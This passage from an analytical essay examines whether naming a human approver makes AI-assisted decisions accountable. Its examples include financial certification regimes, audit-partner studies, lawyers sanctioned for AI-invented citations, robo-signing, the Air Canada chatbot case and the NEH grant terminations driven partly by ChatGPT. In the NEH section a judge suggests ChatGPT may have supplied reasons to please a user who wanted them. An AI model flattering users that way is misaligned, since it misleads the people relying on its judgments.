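Organisations also want a name so that somebody is answerable if things go wrong. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Regulators' Scary Demand on Insurance AI*, an opinion article by the researcher Rachel Hor, urges insurers to attach a named individual to every high-stakes AI decision, such as a denied claim. Hor makes the fair point that accuracy figures describe the model in general and don't show what anyone checked in the disputed case. Hor also wants reviewers to have the authority, training and time to disagree. But an insurer that can quickly produce the name may still have denied a valid claim.

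Financial law has two well-known systems of personal accountability, and both operate far above the level of individual decisions. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. Under section 302, they state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also state that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. A knowingly false certification under section 906 is a crime.

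The executives certify what they know and the existence of a system that should bring problems to their attention. They don't claim to have checked every invoice. Many companies support this with sub-certifications, in which managers further down sign similar statements about their own areas. If everyone signs because the person below has signed, the extra signatures add no checking. Section 404 therefore also requires larger companies to have an outside auditor test the controls.

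The UK's Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally passed a version that made managers prove they had taken such steps, but repealed it in 2016, so the regulator now has to prove they did not. By contrast, Colorado's presumption about AI scores puts the burden of proof on the employer.

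A senior manager who is accountable for a lending operation has reasons to find out whether its scoring model works, and usually has the power to stop using it. Keller has neither the budget to test the tool nor the authority to switch it off. Putting Keller's name on the refusal makes Keller easier to blame but gives the association's leadership no new reason to examine the tool.

### Does naming a person improve the work?

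Researchers have been able to study this question in auditing itself, because several countries began requiring firms to name the partner in charge of each audit. Previously, the report carried only the firm's name. Supporters expected partners to take more care if their own reputations were at stake.

Britain required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally for financial years beginning in or after April 2008. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change. They couldn't observe audit quality directly, so they used indirect measures such as abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting adjustments its ordinary business does not explain. Large abnormal accruals can mean that managers manipulated the figures and auditors allowed it.

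Abnormal accruals fell after the rule took effect, and fewer companies reported profits that just met a target. Auditors issued more qualified opinions, in which they state a reservation about the accounts. Share prices also tracked reported earnings more closely. Audits became more expensive, which may have been because partners did more work or because they charged more for bearing greater personal risk.

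The timing is a problem for this study because the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious and companies' profits were unusual. Carcello and Li tried to address this by also comparing British companies with companies in other countries. That removes any effect the crisis had on all the countries equally, but not the effect of anything that affected Britain differently.

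The American rule took longer. On 11 October 2011, the PCAOB proposed requiring firms to disclose the partner's name, according to its *News Releases*, but firms only had to comply for audit reports issued from 31 January 2017. They name the partner on a form in a public database, and the partner does not have to sign the audit report personally.

Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the rule's first results with a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much audits changed among companies the rule affected and subtracts the change over the same period among companies it affected less or not at all. They found little sign that the rule had changed the quality or price of audits. Blay and colleagues (2014) had also found no clear improvement after the Netherlands made partners sign.

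The British and American results may differ for several reasons. Signing a report in one's own name may make a partner more careful than being named on a form that a colleague files. American partners were also already under heavy scrutiny, because PCAOB inspectors knew who led each audit and could punish them. Publishing the name added only public attention, and there was little of that. *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?* (Doxey et al., 2021) found little evidence that investors responded to the new disclosures. The crisis may also have made the British effect look larger than it was, and the first American study may have ended before reputation had time to affect behaviour.

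The studies don't justify much confidence that naming a person improves the work. The most encouraging result, from Britain, concerns audit partners, who were unusually well placed to respond to being named. A partner leads a team for months, decides what it examines and can refuse to sign. If being named has only a doubtful effect on someone with that much control, it probably has less effect on an officer with sixty files waiting.

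### Effective challenge

American bank regulators developed a different safeguard for the models banks use to lend, price and manage risk. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Under the guidance, this depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Someone who reported to the model's developer, could not follow the mathematics or had no say in the outcome would provide little effective challenge.

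In effective challenge, the challenger tests the analysis by examining the model's data and assumptions and comparing its predictions with what later happened. The findings apply to every decision the model informs. Someone who challenged the association's screening tool would probably notice that it ignores vouchers, but would be less likely to notice one misattributed eviction unless they checked a sample of records against the courts' own. A reviewer with access to the file would be better placed to catch that error.

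On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which should come from people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It also notes that even a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it. Applying a general credit score to a subsidised tenancy is this kind of misuse. A bank should still validate a model it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

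In other respects the new guidance is less demanding. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 stated no size threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. The new definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. A test that divides earnings by rent would not count as a model on its own, even though the housing tool's error is in that test.

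The largest gap concerns newer AI. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are changing so quickly. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of both kinds.

Even with effective challenge, auditors can rely too much on a signature. Under the revised guidance, a bank's internal auditors generally assess whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it. An auditor could simply confirm that a validation report exists and that a qualified person signed it, but assessing rigor well would require reading the report to see what the challenger tested, what they found and whether the bank changed anything.

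### Doubts about reviewing each output

Generative AI puts more strain on case-by-case review because one system can produce thousands of fluent documents, each with different possible mistakes. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, February 2026) reported that people in the financial industry had told the Bank of England that this form of oversight was failing as regulated firms used AI on a larger scale.

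Officials then expressed similar doubts. In May 2026, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before using generative AI.

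This is close to the logic of the Senior Managers Regime. The person responsible for a process can change its data, software or staffing, while a person who reviews outputs can only accept or reject them. The officials' remarks aren't a new rule, and they don't mean that nobody should review outputs. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Financial Stability Board's account of sound practice lists six forms of human oversight, including direct approval of every decision, and the Board asks firms to choose among them according to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use.

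American regulators have sounded more comfortable with human reviewers. In a May 2026 report, the OCC supported banks' measured adoption of generative and agentic AI with human oversight built into their workflows, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing these systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework (OCC, 2026) lists human-in-the-loop controls alongside testing, data governance and independent challenge. The OCC used AI to prepare the framework, and a footnote states that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but it doesn't name that person or describe what they checked.

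The framework also suggests that a bank's risk rating for an AI system may depend partly on how much human oversight the system has. A bank could therefore add a reviewer, give the system a lower rating and do less independent validation. This would be dangerous if the reviewer approved nearly everything instead of catching most of the system's errors. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, which leaves individual examiners to judge how much weight to give a reviewer.

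## Why do courts accept a signature, and whom do they hold answerable?

An auditor can ask an officer how they reviewed a file, but someone who challenges a US government decision in court usually can't question the official who made it. Courts apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume officials did their duty properly unless a challenger brings clear evidence otherwise. If the law required an official to weigh the evidence and the official signed the order, the court will normally assume the official weighed it.

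The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) collects the reasons scholars give for the presumption: it keeps courts from being overwhelmed by disputes about procedure, keeps judges out of politics and respects the work of career staff. ProPublica describes it as a shield that the government uses often and almost always successfully.

### The Morgan cases

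The rule against questioning officials comes from a long dispute over fees for selling livestock. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that selling agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute allowed this only after a "full hearing", and the order stated that the Secretary had carefully considered the entire record. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

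In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the agents alleged that the Secretary had taken responsibility for an order without hearing anything, while the oral argument was heard by an acting secretary who took no responsibility for the order. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agents were entitled to try to prove this. If an official's own account settled the matter, officials could satisfy any legal condition just by asserting that they had met it. "The one who decides must hear," the Court wrote. Assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise it.

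The Secretary then testified that he had read parts of the record, which included about 10,000 pages of transcript, to get a general sense of it. He had also read the agents' briefs at home and discussed the case with his staff. He then signed 180 findings that the staff had written, changing only a few of the rates. When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the justices declined to examine how closely he had studied the evidence and assumed that he understood it well enough. They still struck down the order, mainly because the staff who wrote the findings had also argued the government's side, and the agents never had a chance to see and answer the findings. Five weeks later, when the Court refused a rehearing, it added that the Secretary had not made the findings on his own consideration of the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier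 assumption.

The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and the trial court let the agents question him at length about how he had reached it. In 1941 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question a judge in that way, and the Court thought an official doing similar work deserved the same respect.

The 1936 decision makes deliberation a legal duty, and the 1941 decision removes the most direct way to prove that an official neglected it. A court that can't ask whether the Secretary read the file has little evidence beyond what he signed. Under a narrow exception described in Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, a challenger who makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour may be able to introduce evidence from outside the official record.

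Courts have used that exception more freely since January 2025. By March 2026, Just Security had identified 90 cases in which judges expressed distrust of the federal government's factual statements. In *Trump v. Cook*, a 2026 case about the removal of a Federal Reserve governor, the Supreme Court repeated its earlier remark that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* describes this as a signal to lower courts. But judges have mostly become suspicious of false explanations, and an official who approves whatever a model drafts may be honest, which would leave a challenger with no lie to point to.

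The presumption also rests on assumptions that AI undermines. The 1936 Court let officials rely on "competent subordinates" to analyse the evidence, but presuming that an official did their duty gives no reason to think a model summarised 10,000 pages accurately. Software also keeps records the Department of Agriculture never had, and a log might show that an official spent nine seconds on each file. The *Morgan* cases don't settle whether a court that relies on such a log is probing the official's mind or just reading a document.

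According to Crootof and colleagues, one way the law encourages organisations to keep a human in the loop is by shielding their decisions from challenge. In the United States, this protection mainly benefits government bodies. If the refused housing applicant sued a private association, the applicant's lawyer could question Keller under oath about what Keller had read.

### A signature as a personal duty

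A lawyer's signature carries a more specific promise than Keller's click on "approve". Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer must sign every written motion and similar paper in a federal civil case. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The official summary of a 1991 U.S. Supreme Court ruling describes the essence of Rule 11 as "signing denotes merit".

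In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only the individual lawyer who signed a court paper could be punished under the federal rule on signed papers as it then stood. Ray LeFlore, a lawyer in a copyright case, had claimed that the other side forged his client's signature. The trial court found that the claim had no basis and that LeFlore had not investigated it enough. It ordered his firm to pay $100,000, then moved half of the penalty to LeFlore because the firm had not existed for much of the case. The Supreme Court reasoned that a signature meant the lawyer had applied their own judgment, so the lawyer could not leave the checking to a partner or a trusted subordinate.

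The lower court had wanted to punish the firm because that would give firms a reason to monitor their lawyers. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that giving the signer a stronger reason to take care might achieve more. Justice Marshall, the only dissenter, saw no need to choose, since a lawyer might be more careful if a mistake could hurt both the lawyer and the firm.

The 1993 amendments to the federal rules adopted Marshall's position. Courts must now hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, according to the current text in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*. The amendments also made penalties optional, whereas the old rule had required them.

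### Invented citations

Generative AI has severely tested this arrangement, because language models sometimes invent court decisions that look real. Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of rulings in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The legal-data company Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases in it on 12 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. Less than ten months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had reported 712 worldwide.

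Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves, but 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 of these from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. The figures include warnings as well as penalties. They don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed. The database also excludes invented cases that lawyers found and deleted before filing.

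In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Such errors can also occur in cases with much at stake, such as a murder appeal in which ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to the Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

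Responsibility was clear in these cases, but the false material still reached the court. The lawyers were far better placed than Keller to catch the error. They had the training to recognise a false citation and the authority to remove it, and looking up a case takes a few minutes.

Specialised legal research tools also give false information. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study which found that leading tools did so 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. It also mentions a new state rule that requires filings to include a verification that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This is probably more useful than another general promise of care, because the lawyer knows exactly what to check and anyone can test whether the statement is true. However, a lawyer in a hurry can still sign it without checking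 the authorities.

### Robo-signing

Employees of American mortgage companies had already been signing legal documents in bulk. In about half the states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. To win without a trial, lenders usually filed an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee claimed personal knowledge of the loan and confirmed the default and the amount owed.

Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 affidavits and other documents a month, which works out to about one per working minute. He did not check the loan records behind them or sign in front of a notary, although the papers said he had. Employees of other large lenders gave similar testimony, and in autumn 2010 several companies suspended foreclosures. The practice became known as robo-signing.

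Homeowners' lawyers uncovered it by questioning the signers under oath. If Stephan had been a federal official making a decision, the 1941 *Morgan* ruling would normally have protected him from those questions.

Lenders first treated the affair as a paperwork problem. In October 2010 Bank of America announced it would replace 102,000 affidavits and said its foreclosure decisions had been accurate. About a week later, it acknowledged errors in 10 to 25 of the first several hundred files it checked. Federal regulators then examined about 2,800 files from 14 companies. In their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), they concluded that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans, though a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower was in bankruptcy. The regulators worked mostly from the companies' own files, so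 they could easily have missed payments that a company had recorded wrongly.

Many of the signers therefore swore falsely that they knew the facts, even though what they swore about the debt was correct. Keller's case is the reverse, because the approval was genuine but the refusal was wrong. If people who had read the files had signed new affidavits, they could have truthfully sworn to what they knew, but they would not have discovered a payment missing from those files.

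In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It required people who sign affidavits to have personal knowledge of the facts and to review the records before signing, and it appointed a monitor to check compliance. Few individuals faced criminal charges. The best known was Lorraine Brown, an executive at a document-processing company whose staff had signed other people's names on a huge scale. She was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013.

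### Liable but not in control

Holding the signer responsible makes most sense if the signer could have prevented the error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in automated systems the blame often lands on a person who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

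One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

The idea fits less well with a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for weak safety planning and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver could have watched the road and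 so deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes a similar problem in self-driving cars, border checks based on passenger data, and the moderation of Facebook posts. Wagner calls an essentially automated process "quasi-automation" when an organisation adds a person mainly to rubber-stamp its results. Wagner's tests of real control, which include time, qualifications, access to information and authority to change the result, closely match the evidence that Colorado's new rules accept from employers.

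By these measures, the lawyers who filed invented cases were not in a crumple zone, because they chose how much to check and could have prevented the error. Stephan is a harder case. He could have refused to sign, and he knew he was swearing to things he had not checked, but his employer set a pace of 10,000 documents a month, which no one could have reviewed properly. Keller had even less control and, unlike Stephan, made no false statement.

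Keller would probably not have to pay the applicant, since employers are usually legally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. Keller would more likely be warned or dismissed. The association could then announce that it had dealt with the problem, even though the tool still ignored vouchers.

Judges can consider how much control someone had. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (November 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated citations, but imposed $3,000 penalties on only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and had accepted responsibility anyway. Clients can also lose their case over false citations, though they are the people least able to check them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New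 York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 after already imposing a sanction that ended the case.

### Does liability lead to better review?

The usual reply to Elish and Wagner is that liability encourages organisations to fix these problems. A company that expects to pay for its reviewers' mistakes has a reason to give them more time, train them and buy better software. Marshall made this argument about law firms, and it is plausible. But it assumes that errors come to light, that penalties cost more than careful review, and that whoever sets the workload bears the cost.

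Invented citations are unusually easy to expose, because an opponent has good reason to look them up. But the penalties are small. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the American entries that involved lawyers and recorded a sum of more than a dollar. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, each takes five minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $500. If the $3,000 is the lawyer's only concern, checking saves money only when skipping it carries more than a one-in-six chance of a penalty. Most lawyers also care about suspension, lost clients and public embarrassment, which is probably why many of them do check.

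The growth in cases since 2023 doesn't prove that penalties don't work, because lawyers' use of AI also grew rapidly, and courts and opponents learned what to look for. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations could have fallen while the number of cases rose. In a more troubling Mississippi case, *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, decided in December 2025, the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing AI, according to Charlotin. The court disqualified the lawyers, imposed a financial penalty and ordered an audit of all their past filings. Neither the training the lawyers had attended nor the earlier cases had been enough to prevent further misuse, though other firms may respond differently.

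The mortgage settlement is better evidence for the reply, because it did force large companies to change how they prepared affidavits. Signing a false affidavit was already illegal, but that had not stopped them. They changed after a very large penalty, along with detailed rules for signers and someone to check that the rules were followed. Courts have begun to do something similar with lawyers. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit also imposed a certification requirement on the firm for two years.

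Liability would probably help the refused housing applicant less, because the association pays nothing for an error that stays hidden. Nobody on the other side is paid to check the association's work, and the applicant doesn't know about the stranger's eviction.

### When the organisation is liable

An organisation can also be liable for its software's output when no human reviewed it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada's policy, set out on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards and did not get the reduction.

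In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

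The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum is trivial for an airline. But the tribunal asked what the airline had done to make its answers accurate, and having an employee approve each answer would not have fully answered that question. The regional court in Kiel, Germany, took a similar view the same month, when it held a business-information service liable for publishing a false report that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The service had argued that the mistake came from a fully automated process, but the court held the service responsible because it had chosen to use that process.

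In July 2024, a federal judge in California extended the idea to a software supplier, Workday. Derek Mobley had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's systems, and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that employers made the hiring decisions. The judge let the main discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software. The judge did not decide whether the tools discriminated. If the theory succeeds, the company that can repair a faulty model will bear part of the cost of its faults.

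This defence has also failed for government bodies. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* reports that, in a May 2026 ruling on cancelled humanities grants, a federal court in New York held that the government could not avoid liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT".

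## What did a court find when it looked behind the signature on 1,400 grant terminations?

In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers, museums and other organisations. The notices carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman and the only official approver. The case is unusual because the plaintiffs obtained the spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony behind the decision. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, 7 May 2026), Judge McMahon found that two officials from outside the agency had chosen which grants to end, partly with ChatGPT, and that McDonald had no real control over the result.

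### Selecting the grants

Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award its grants. Applications normally go through expert panels, the staff and a council of private citizens before the chairperson decides. Terminations were very rare. An official who had worked at the agency for about two decades could recall only a couple, when recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. In another order, he told agency heads to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office. On paper, agency heads made the decisions with DOGE's advice.

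NEH staff began by reviewing grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each grant's connection to the listed subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders, who sent them the staff's spreadsheet the next day. Before joining the administration, neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

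Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's short description, its amount and how much money remained unspent. They did not read the applications or visit the projects' websites.

Fox then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's description with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

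Many of the answers made little sense. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT's answer was yes, on the grounds that the project showed the industry's influence on local officials, and it included the tag "#DEI". The answer was also yes for the restoration of the oldest building in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. A project to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra got a yes because it would share "valuable cultural heritage".

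McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have been supplying reasons to satisfy a user who seemed to want them. The ruling cites no test of this possibility, and the prompt explains much of the result without it. Nearly every museum or history project has some connection to culture or education, and the words "at all" encourage a yes even when the connection is faint.

The judge chose striking examples, so they don't give an error rate. Nobody could calculate one without first deciding what counted as DEI. To validate ChatGPT for this task, Fox would have needed that definition and a set of grants that knowledgeable people had already classified under it, and he had neither.

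A careful reviewer might still have caught the worst answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify one grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. As far as anyone could show, his override rate (the share of AI outputs a reviewer changes or rejects) was zero.

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to make the termination lists. The lists included about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government ended solely because this process had marked them as DEI. Most of the other terminated grants had no DEI mark but dated from the Biden years.

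### What did the named approver do?

McDonald received the lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

McDonald objected to some of the choices. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation.

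The written rationales helped McDonald more than the rationale about income helped Keller in the housing case. Some were so weak that he could see the problem without opening the application. ChatGPT had linked a project to digitise historical books with movable flaps to "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers later showed McDonald that rationale, he agreed that it mischaracterised the grant. A plausible rationale for a badly summarised project would have been much harder to catch. When McDonald did notice errors, he had no power to correct them.

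The DOGE officials also pressured McDonald. On 31 March, Fox wrote that they were getting "pressure from the top" and would prefer him to remain on their side, but that he should let them know if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

DOGE staff drafted the notices and, with McDonald's permission, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom. Fox sent notices from an email account outside the agency, and on 3 April told McDonald that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out that night.

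One version of the notice told recipients that their grant materially failed to comply with its terms, although nobody had checked any particular recipient's compliance. It cited a presidential order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. An auditor who saw only this notice would have found a name, a title, a date and a legal basis. Keller's file contained similar evidence, but Keller had at least clicked "approve" on the individual case.

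McDonald testified during the lawsuit that he had been "the final decider". Judge McMahon called his name on the notices "a fig leaf". The judge rejected McDonald's testimony because it contradicted his own email and he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. Other officials had also told recipients in writing that DOGE had ended their grants, and one told them that "this was not an agency decision".

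McDonald still bears some responsibility. He shared the general aim of a "clean slate", and he could have refused to let his name be used. A refusal might not have saved any grants, though, because Fox treated his cooperation as optional in the message. In Baum and Laux's terms, McDonald was neither a gate nor a switch, because the decision could go ahead without him and he could not change it.

### How the process came to light

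When the judge first ruled, in July 2025, the evidence included no details of how DOGE had used ChatGPT or selected the grants. The judge temporarily blocked the terminations on free-speech grounds but held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority. Ten months later, the plaintiffs won on that point too, largely because of what they had learned since the first ruling.

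In September 2025 the government filed what it certified as the administrative record, the materials behind an official decision. McMahon counted 27 documents, while the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a history of the related case that the judge decided at the same time, gives the number as 23. All of them came from the NEH. They contained no explanation of how anyone had selected the grants, who had applied the criteria or what information those people had reviewed, and nothing about the keyword searches or ChatGPT.

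On 18 December the judge ordered the government to complete the record with everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly, including material from DOGE. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 but withheld 96 as confidential legal communications. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge ordered it to hand those over too. The final ruling stated that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

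The plaintiffs could also question McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh under oath, which the 1941 *Morgan* ruling would normally have prevented. The judge had told the government in September that this was primarily a free-speech case, in which such evidence-gathering was "entirely appropriate". Plaintiffs with only a routine challenge to an agency's reasoning might not have got the same access.

McMahon explained why the record had to be complete by relying on *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a 2019 Supreme Court case about a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Commerce Secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting-rights law. Documents showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department requested it, and that his own department had sought out the request. The Supreme Court held that the official explanation was contrived.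 It said that officials must give genuine reasons for important decisions so that courts and the public can examine them, and that accepting a contrived reason would make judicial review an "empty ritual".

McMahon applied that reasoning to a record that left out the real selection process, so the court could not tell whether the reasons in the notices had driven the decision. The principle is useful against concealment, but it would help less against an agency that openly filed its prompt and every answer. That agency would have given its real reason, and a court would need some other basis for objecting that the reason was poor.

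ChatGPT made the process easier to reconstruct because the spreadsheet held written sentences about many grants, which the plaintiffs' lawyers could read back to Fox. If he had skimmed the descriptions and marked them himself, he might have left only a column of yeses and noes. Other evidence may have disappeared, because the officials had also used the messaging app Signal and set messages to delete automatically. The judge declined to penalise the government for this, partly because the plaintiffs had already proved their case without the messages.

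### Which parts of the ruling depended on ChatGPT?

The judge ruled that DOGE had acted without legal authority and that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

The ruling on authority concerned who made the decision. Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, and a presidential order could not give it any. ChatGPT's involvement was part of the evidence that DOGE had run the process, but the legal problem would have been the same if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application and judged it well. McDonald's signature mattered most to this ground because the government said he had made the decision. If he really had, this ground would have failed as the judge framed it, though the other two could still have succeeded.

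The free-speech ruling concerned the reason for the terminations. The government may set priorities for a funding programme within limits set by Congress, but it may not withdraw grants for private work because it dislikes the views expressed. McMahon found that it had done this by targeting projects it associated with DEI and grants it associated with the Biden administration. Fox's prompt was strong evidence that the government had targeted DEI. The targeting of Biden-era grants did not depend on ChatGPT, since the date of an award was enough to make it a target.

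Even with a perfectly accurate classifier, the government would still have violated free speech by picking out projects for their viewpoint. When the government argued that the court would have to examine whether each grant really involved DEI, McMahon replied that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct". The bizarre examples make the process look careless, but the violation didn't depend on them.

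ChatGPT's answers mattered most to the equal-protection ruling, which concerned the use of race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants for termination. The judge relied on Fox's keyword list and on the rationales, hundreds of which were based on a protected characteristic. For example, ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, because the film explored an event that affected Black civil rights. It also flagged a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but not a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas.

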